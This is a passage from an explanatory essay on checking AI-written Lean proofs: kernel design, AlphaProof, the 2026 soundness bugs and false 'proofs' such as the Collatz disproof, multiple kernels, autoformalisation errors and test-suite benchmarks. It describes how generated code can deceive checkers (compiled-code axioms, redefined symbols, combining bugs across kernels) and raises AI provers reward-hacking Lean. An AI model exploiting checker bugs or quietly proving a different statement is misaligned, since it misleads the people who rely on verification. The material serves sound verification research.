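  ⟨17, 23, by decide⟩
```

The part between the first colon and the `:=` is the theorem. It states that there are natural numbers *a* and *b*, both greater than 1, whose product is 391. As a type, it describes a package of two numbers and evidence that they meet the three conditions. The second line supplies such a package. The words `by decide` call a *tactic*, a small program that writes part of the term, here by doing the arithmetic. If the second line had 24 instead of 23, the product would be 408, there would be no evidence for the last condition, and Lean would report an error.

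The proof of a theorem about every natural number is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that the statement holds for that number. The function is a finite piece of text, so the checker can examine it once instead of trying the numbers one by one.

Lean checks proofs with its *kernel*, which its manual describes as a minimal program that does nothing except check proof terms. Everything else in Lean helps people produce those terms, including the tactics and the *elaborator*, which turns the short notation people type into full terms. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An AI system that writes Lean code also helps produce terms. It may guess, copy or misunderstand the problem, but its proof still counts if the kernel accepts the term, so nobody has to trust the system.

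People still have to trust the kernel and the logic it implements. They also have to trust that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, because the kernel cannot check this.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind generator trained on Lean's verdicts. AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's method to proofs. A position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. Lean computes which goals remain after each move, and the game ends when there are none.

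AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Each tactic subtracts one point, so an estimate of −5 means about five more steps. The search differs from AlphaZero's when a tactic splits one goal into several. A proof needs all of them, so AlphaProof values the position by the hardest one. If one new goal is an estimated three steps from a proof and the other ten, the position's value is −10.

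Training needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of the same problem. The statements came without proofs. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and the proofs that Lean accepted became training examples. A bad translation did little harm, because the reward for solving it was still correct even though the problem differed from the original. AlphaProof also trained while working on the hardest problems, by generating many variants of each and learning from those it could solve.

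At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that their combined score was at silver-medal level, a first for AI. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the researchers noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

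AlphaProof has a learned evaluator, as KataGo does, but mistakes in it matter less. KataGo loses games through errors in evaluating a ring of stones, whereas a wrong evaluation of a goal only makes AlphaProof spend time on a dead end or miss a proof. Every finished proof goes through the kernel, so AlphaProof cannot end up with a false theorem unless the kernel itself is wrong.

### Lean's ladder of checks

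A reader who receives a Lean file has to find out what the kernel accepted. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official advice in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author was trying to prove the theorem. Malicious code is designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones, even though there may be no harmful intent behind them.

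The manual recommends stronger checks as the reasons for suspicion grow:

| Check | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Show that the kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, taking the imported files as given | An imported file has a gap or an extra assumption |
| Axiom listing | Lists every unproved assumption behind the theorem, including those in imported files | A program in the files added a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
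| Rechecking with lean4checker | Reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again | The code changed the meaning of the statement, or tampered with the stored files or the computer |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, checks an exported copy, and compares the statement with a trusted one | The kernel has a bug, the isolation fails, or the trusted statement is wrong |
| External kernels | Check the same exported copy with independently written programs | The kernels share a bug, or the proof exploits a different bug in each |

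The second check exists because Lean lets authors leave gaps in proofs. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean then assumes the statement for now and records the gap as an axiom. A finished proof normally depends on no axioms beyond three that the Lean Language Reference calls standard and benign. One of these makes two statements equal if each implies the other.

In *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Trail of Bits (2026) gives an example of a false proof that passes the first check and fails the second. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof is famously long, but the security company produced a Lean "proof" of a few lines, with check marks beside it. It used an option that lets compiled code do a calculation faster than the kernel would. For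 one text-handling function, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's definition in Lean. The two answers contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because it had accepted the compiled result as an extra axiom, which appeared in the listing as a fourth entry beside the usual three.

Rechecking and axiom listing both miss redefined symbols. Jason Rute pointed out on a Lean forum that code can redefine a familiar symbol so that a statement looks like ordinary arithmetic but means something else. The kernel then correctly accepts a proof of the altered statement. Rute (2025) worried that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning could find such tricks and use them repeatedly.

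Comparator deals with this by starting from a file the user trusts, which states the theorem without its proof. It builds the submitted code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a malicious program can do no damage, and exports the finished terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it runs those terms through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, allow only the three standard axioms and switch off the second kernel.

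### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians have tried to settle it for almost a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof had no gaps, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external kernel, accepted it. But it was wrong, and de Moura's postmortem explains how it passed.

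On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False`, which has no valid proof in Lean, and reported it. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug could let a false proof be accepted even when people used comparator.

The official kernel had failed to check part of a definition. Lean lets people define new types from old ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested definition like this, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition, and in rare cases this step dropped part of the original before the kernel had checked it. The elaborator ordinarily catches a faulty part first, but a program could bypass that check by sending its definition straight to the kernel.

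Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug: it didn't verify a name in a different kind of expression. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the skipped part. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

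Two kernels with unrelated bugs would hardly ever both accept the same accidental error. A second kernel gives less protection against a generator that is looking for a false proof, because the generator can search for a bug in each kernel and combine them. Multiplying the kernels' error rates on ordinary proofs is almost useless for estimating that protection.

The episode also showed that two kernels may be less independent than they seem. Lean4lean, a third kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its author had ported that part of the official code. Lean4lean is also a long-running project to prove that a Lean kernel is correct. The proof had not yet reached the faulty part, and de Moura writes that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

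Some people proposed restricting the features that let programs send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write the stored proof files by hand or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

### The bug hunt

Three days earlier, the developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) rated it less serious than the Collatz bug. An attacker could use it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator was safe from it.

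After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura's postmortem of 1 August lists six fixes from the search. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) class three of the faults as soundness bugs, meaning ways to prove something false, one as a possible soundness bug, and two as having no known effect on soundness. Only one of the six faults could have let comparator accept a false proof when running with the official kernel alone.

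On 21 August, another release fixed more soundness bugs, including one caused by a time-saving shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal. The check sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. This is harmless on its own, because it only makes the kernel reject more. But the kernel also stored groups of expressions it had found equal, and treated two expressions as equal if both had been found equal to a third. Its results therefore depended on the order of earlier checks, and an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different false proofs.

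Two other problems lay outside the kernel's logic, in the large amount of software that this small program runs on. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe a counter in Lean's memory management that could overflow on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory, and an attacker could develop the overflow into a proof of `False`. Older versions of the library that Lean uses for very large numbers could also produce wrong results in rare cases.

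Lean was not alone. Breitner writes that the same short spike of bug discoveries reached other proof assistants.

### Whether a second kernel helps

Lawrence Paulson, who created the older proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson from the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026). Lean's developers had long argued that complete proof terms are worth storing because other programs can check them. Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and that nanoda had also accepted the invalid proof this time. He compared storing the terms to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

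Two days later de Moura reported such cases, so Paulson's objection was out of date as a claim about the record. Nanoda had caught all of the further bugs that the AI-assisted search had found by then.

One of the false proofs that prompted the 21 August release passed both the official kernel and nanoda through a bug that the developers believe lean4lean does not have. Nanoda did reject both of the OpenAI agent's proofs that exploited the equality shortcut, and the memory problem did not affect it. A second kernel therefore stops many false proofs but not all, and a third, written differently, can stop some of the rest.

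Paulson's other argument is about the size of the kernel and does not depend on this record. Isabelle and its relatives follow a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner in which a theorem is a protected type of data that only a small set of functions, one for each rule of logic, can create. The rest of the program can produce theorems only by calling those functions, so the system does not need to store the whole proof. The kernel also starts from very few principles, and developers build nested types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel. A mistake in that work makes a construction fail but cannot make a false theorem pass. Lean handles nested types inside its kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that part. Paulson adds that handling recursive functions in the kernel caused several soundness bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant that stores proof terms. He recommends HOL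 Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, while acknowledging that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

De Moura answers that storing proof terms lets the kernel run in a separate process from the code that produced the proof. This matters most when that code comes from a stranger or an AI system. The two arguments are compatible, because a small kernel has fewer places for a bug and a stored proof can be checked again independently. Lean's developers have since acted on part of Paulson's case and begun work on simpler kernels.

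### Whether AI systems exploit these bugs unasked

The people who produced these false proofs were looking for bugs or showing that they existed. Another worry is that an AI system asked for a real proof might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical. As of early December 2026, he had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. In February 2026, Baliuka (2026) had written much the same on the Lean forum about language models and benchmarks, but expected that training models directly on whether Lean accepts their proofs might change this.

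These observations come from two people, and no one has published a systematic search for such cases. They also concern agents that try to cheat, but reward hacking can happen without any attempt to cheat. Rute's May 2025 list of ways Lean had been tricked already included a subtle case involving the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose prover was trained on Lean's verdicts.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

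Breitner thought the real remedy was a kernel mathematically proved never to accept a false statement. On 30 July, while on leave, he began an experiment with Anthropic's Claude. The first version was a modified nanoda that justified every step in a simpler logical system. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

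The kernel that succeeded, con-leche, has a proof that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each term. The type `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no element to assign to a proof of `False`, so con-leche cannot accept one. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, credits Claude with writing both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

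The proof rules out false theorems caused by programming mistakes in the kernel, and it also answers doubts about whether Lean's logic is consistent. But it relies on assumptions, the first of which is that the set theory in the model contains no contradiction. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* states that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, infinities so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Many set theorists work with much stronger assumptions.

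The second assumption is that the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly, even though distrust of that kernel was the reason for writing con-leche. This circularity is less damaging than it seems because the soundness bugs of summer 2026 needed specially constructed input. For the kernel to have wrongly accepted the proof, the proof would have to contain such input, by accident or design.

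The third concerns Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program. The proof is about con-leche as written in Lean, and a compiler bug could make the running program behave differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler. A false proof could pass both programs only if it triggered a matching fault in both compilers.

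On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, although proved programs are often slow. Since October 2026, Lean has included both programs along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs all four. By December, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where developers test independent kernels, had 36 checkers. The Lean project (2026) says it encourages so many because a disagreement between two kernels reveals bugs that neither would reveal alone.

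### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, dates from 1859. It states that, apart from a known series of exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. No person could have read it in the time that followed, so the first judgement of the proof depended on the checkers.

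Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the first day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The official kernel accepted every file when it replayed them one at a time. Sutherland also exported the whole proof as plain data, 61.6 GB in size, for the external kernels:

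| Kernel | Result on the first day | Time |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted the full export | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the full export | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files | Five files needed a higher limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Declined to check it | – |
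| Official kernel on the full export | Still running | Uses only one thread |

In the fourth row, the older versions stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one kind of type in it. Con-leche's own proof guarantees soundness but not completeness, and in this case closing the gap took a few hours and an update.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the export, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. The checkers worked on exported data, so any malicious code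 in the original files could not have interfered with them.

Kumar's false proof from July had passed one official kernel and one outdated external one. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass all of these checkers, including two with proofs of soundness, in the same way. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but the kernels' acceptance does not explain it, and the communities looked forward to mathematicians working out its new ideas.

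### The cost of very large proofs

Anyone can check a proof with a small kernel only if the proof is a manageable size. Mathlib, which hundreds of people wrote over many years, has 2.5 million lines. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to write a complete, valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than 13 million lines of Lean.

Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena Project's blog to examine the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that he put the files in a sandbox, since unknown AI-written code could in theory delete everything on the computer, and tried to compile them. The computer very quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled there.

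This arrangement weakens one advantage of formal proof, which is that anyone can in principle repeat the check. Here the person doing the check had to borrow a machine from the company whose work he was checking. The exported Riemann proof was easier to check because nobody had to recompile the source. Even so, a full comparator run needs about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, according to Sutherland's instructions, and the fastest independent check, with con-leche, needs about 50 GB of memory. A university department can meet these requirements, but they are too high for an ordinary laptop.

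Proofs are still growing. De Moura mentions one of more than 50 million lines, for a theorem in information theory, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. An external kernel currently receives the entire development as one export and checks it from the beginning, which does not scale to that size. The Lean team is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, which would let an external kernel check only the parts that have changed since the last run.

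## Whether the checked statement is the intended theorem

The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could compare its theorem with a vetted statement already in Mathlib. For many other theorems, someone first has to write the statement in Lean, and increasingly an AI does this. *Autoformalisation* is this automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. If the translation is wrong, even a perfect kernel will certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem, much as the multiplication check accepted 1 and 391 under a careless specification.

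### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

For anyone judging a Lean proof, Xena recommends asking first whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The blog's example is a plausible attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which in essence reads:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, if *n* is at least 3, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* never equals *zⁿ*, whatever natural numbers *x*, *y* and *z* are. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers. The corrected statement has to require both *x* and *y* to be positive, because requiring only *z* to be positive still allows 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

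This mistake does limited harm. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so the generator's work is wasted but nobody is misled. A mistake that leaves the statement true but much easier to prove is worse. Suppose the translator had added the condition that *z* is smaller than *x*. Then *xⁿ* alone exceeds *zⁿ*, and the proof takes a line or two. Lean would accept it, and the translator could still name the result `FermatsLastTheorem`, since the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's name fits its statement.

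### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. The Xena blog counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which presumably leaves some files out, since 45% of 722 is about 325. It reports that for about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Some files prove only intermediate results, and the blog's author suspects that OpenAI published before it had finished formalising them.

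Manuscript 194, for example, offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in every dimension and characteristic. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a ring (a system of numbers or functions that one can add and multiply) is at a point, and the conjecture is that this number never falls when one passes to a certain kind of larger ring. But the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI keeps that statement in a folder of challenges for comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement, so a pass there certifies the corollary but does not establish the conjecture.

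theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, suspects that the Lean code for a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the formalised papers are safer, because one sign error apparently accounts for all three withdrawals. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error was more likely than not to fall among those anyway. A stronger reason to trust the formalised results is that the kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign, although this protects only the statements in the Lean file.

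A dispute over another OpenAI result shows that a file can compile without settling whether it proves the intended theorem. Connes' rigidity conjecture predicts that, for certain groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group completely. In September theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of a paper that calls OpenAI's disproof of the conjecture invalid and supports this with its own Lean files, which compile without gaps. If both sets of files are sound, they cannot contradict each other, so at least one must prove something other than what its author describes. Someone has to read the definitions in both to find out which.

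### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A one-line statement about whole numbers is easy to read. Reading takes much more work when the theorem involves concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define, because the translator has to define them too, and an error in any definition changes the theorem.

The Hodge conjecture asks which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture. In November 2026, the statement alone, without any part of a proof, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions and supporting code on top of Mathlib.

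The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification sorts them all into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the *sporadic* groups. The file with Axiom's statement of the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

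According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification theorem, because if the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no proof could exist. But a proof can't rule out a definition that is too broad and adds extra groups to the list. The statement would then be weaker than the real classification but still true, and Lean would accept its proof.

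### Which Navier–Stokes problem

A faithful translation can still miss the intended theorem if the original wording misses it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems is, roughly, to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can *blow up*, reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, with a written proof and a Lean version. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents had worked on it.

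The official Navier–Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives a Lean version of each. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. Under C and D, solutions can break down in those two settings. But A and B concern a fluid with no outside force, while C and D let the prover choose a force, so A and C can both be true.

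OpenAI proved C. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of a fluid without an outside force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Within two weeks of the announcement, three other mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method works only with a contrived force.

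Howlett is a little unfair to describe the result as the AI exploiting a loophole. The official problem explicitly allows a force, and Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing this approach before OpenAI used it. Córdoba also points out that every known fluid is under some outside force. Still, there is a mismatch between Fefferman's wording and what most specialists hoped to learn, and nobody could have found it by inspecting the Lean code.

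### Proving a theorem and translating a text

A further dispute about the same result concerns the proof instead of the statement. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the AI gets a written proof and a correct formal statement, and has to produce a Lean proof of that statement. It succeeds if Lean accepts the result with no gaps or extra axioms. In the other, the AI has to translate an entire text, so that every definition, lemma and argument in Lean means the same as in the original. Only this kind of translation can show that the written proof is correct.

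Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. This factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the written one would believe a false factorisation.

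An AI that translates a written proof into Lean revises its code until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof contains an error, the AI has to depart from it to produce code that Lean accepts.

### The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code and described two places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which limits how large a function can become after undoing a derivative taken in one fixed direction. The written lemma controls *m* derivatives of the result using *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

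The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series of waves. If *m* + 4 derivatives of the function are bounded, a wave of frequency *k* has size at most a constant times 1/*k*^(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by at most a constant times *k*^*m*, and undoing the directional derivative multiplies it by at most a constant times *k*, which leaves 1/*k*³. The sum is finite because the frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where any exponent greater than 2 is enough. The Lean proof requires one more derivative and sums terms of the order of 1/*k*⁴.

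The written bound appears to be right. The Lean bound is right but weaker, because it needs one more derivative. The function has derivatives of every order, so the weaker bound is enough to prove the final theorem in Lean.

The other, larger mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow, which is one step in showing that two solutions must coincide. The written proof cites a known theorem about how certain operators behave. The Lean proof instead splits the expression differently and uses an easier fact about the same operators, and its final bound contains an additional quantity. The proofs probably differ because a theorem used in Lean must be in the library or proved from scratch. In one respect the Lean result is stronger, because it holds at every moment and the written one only at almost every moment.

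Neither mismatch is a reason to doubt the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad, treats the changed bound as a reason not to consider the result settled, but a formal proof can be valid even if it uses a weaker lemma than the written proof does.

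OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, so the seriousness of the mismatch depends on what "results" covers. The description is fair if the word means the main theorems, but not if it includes every numbered lemma, because Lemma 8.6 is a counterexample.

The written proof matters for other reasons too. A mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 elsewhere would rely on the four-derivative version, which Lean has not checked. Fabian Circelli, one of the three critics, told Reed that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review". The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a related objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, and he does not consider himself to know a result until he has studied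 it and convinced himself. A correct Lean proof that follows a different route from the paper does little to help such a reader understand the paper.

### What the hardness theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This is a much bigger claim than the one about Navier–Stokes, and it rests on an unusual example.

A textbook could list infinitely many polynomials *p*, each with a special variable *n* and at least nine others. For one of them, the author defines *s* as the least natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*s* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if such an *s* exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide this for every polynomial, even with a device that solves the halting problem,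 the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. They then construct similar examples that are harder still, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

An AI can produce Lean code that hides the difficulty. In a simplified case with two other variables, let *p* be *x* + *y* − *n*. For every *n*, *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 solve the equation, so no number qualifies and *r* does not exist. But Lean's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets *s* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the identity. Default values like this one are a practical problem in many other cases too. For instance, Mathlib defines division by zero as zero.

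The theorem is narrower than the slogan suggests. It rules out a translator that, for every possible text, either gives a faithful translation or correctly reports that none exists. It does not rule out a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. Human translators can't decide every case either. The theorem also has no bearing on whether an AI can translate a particular paper, such as the Navier–Stokes one.

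Much of the difficulty also comes from treating a text as untranslatable when the number it mentions doesn't exist. The translator could instead write that some number qualifies and that the identity holds when *s* is the least such number. Bertrand Russell proposed reading phrases like "the least such number" this way in 1905. A program can write that statement for any of the polynomials without determining whether it is true. If no number qualifies, the statement is false and Lean will never accept a proof of it, as with the mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The hard problem then becomes part of proving the statement instead of translating it, and mathematicians are used to having no method of proof that always works.

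### Error rates in practice

A Meta project gives some evidence of how often real translators go wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved about 60% of the book's results, exactly the ones already in Mathlib.

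Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mainly by using other AI models. If McCarthy is right, every translation that passed those checks for that book was wrong. He and Nugent judged only the books they chose to open, so their verdicts don't give an error rate for all 26, and the translators have probably improved since the spring.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller audit with a similar result. In November 2026, a website written by AI models reviewed its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. The review also listed another twenty possible mismatches to check later. In most of those twenty, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the web page discusses the real thing that the definition is meant to represent. AI agents read the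 files and pages, so these counts could be too high or too low.

How much such errors matter depends on the use. They did little harm in AlphaProof's training, but a published theorem has no such tolerance.

### Ways to check a translation

The most dependable method is still for an expert to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Authors can reduce that work by using definitions that Mathlib's reviewers have already examined. If someone else wrote the statement before the proof existed, as with the statements in Google DeepMind's collection, the generator had no chance to adjust it to suit its proof. Comparator can then confirm automatically that the proof proves that statement.

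Testing catches some errors quickly. A program that tries small numbers in the mistaken Fermat statement finds a counterexample at once. Trying to disprove a statement that everyone believes is also a useful check, because an easy disproof usually means that the translation is wrong. To detect a statement that is too weak, one can try to derive known consequences from it. The real theorem implies that 3³ + 4³ is not equal to 5³, but the version with *z* smaller than *x* doesn't cover this case, because 5 is not smaller than 3.

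Another option is to have two translators work separately and ask a prover to show that their statements are equivalent. This test would reject the faulty Fermat statement when paired with a correct one, because the two differ at zero. But two AI models can make the same mistake, much as lean4lean shared a bug with the official kernel, and then the proof of equivalence succeeds even though both statements are wrong.

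One check is to translate the Lean back into English and compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone then has to establish that the second translation is faithful too. This objection is strong for a proof of thousands of lines, but a back-translation of a single short statement can still help a mathematician who doesn't read Lean, provided it spells out conventions such as whether zero counts as a natural number.

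## Software test suites

Programmers usually test software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the ones they expect, because most software has no formal specification that a proof checker could use. A *test suite* is a collection of such tests. Test suites are the standard acceptance rule for AI-written code, both in benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) and in training, where the test results serve as the reward.

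### From a bug fix to a task

Benchmark builders take most of their tasks from the history of open-source projects. Such a project keeps its code, along with every earlier version, in a *repository*. A user's report of a problem is called an *issue*. A developer may then submit a *pull request*, a proposed change that often contains both a repair and new tests for it. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change.

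*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how a program turns a pull request into a task. The program splits the change into two patches, one with the repair and one with the tests, and restores the repository to its state before the repair. The tests must fail with only the test patch applied, which shows that they detect the problem, and pass with both patches applied, which shows that at least one solution exists. An AI system then receives the issue and the old code and writes its own patch, which is accepted if it passes the tests.

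SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, draws its tasks from 12 Python repositories. Each task has tests that the AI system doesn't see. Some fail before the repair and pass after it. Others, called *regression tests*, pass both times and check that a patch doesn't break anything else.

Suppose a repository contains this function for the median of a list:

```
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

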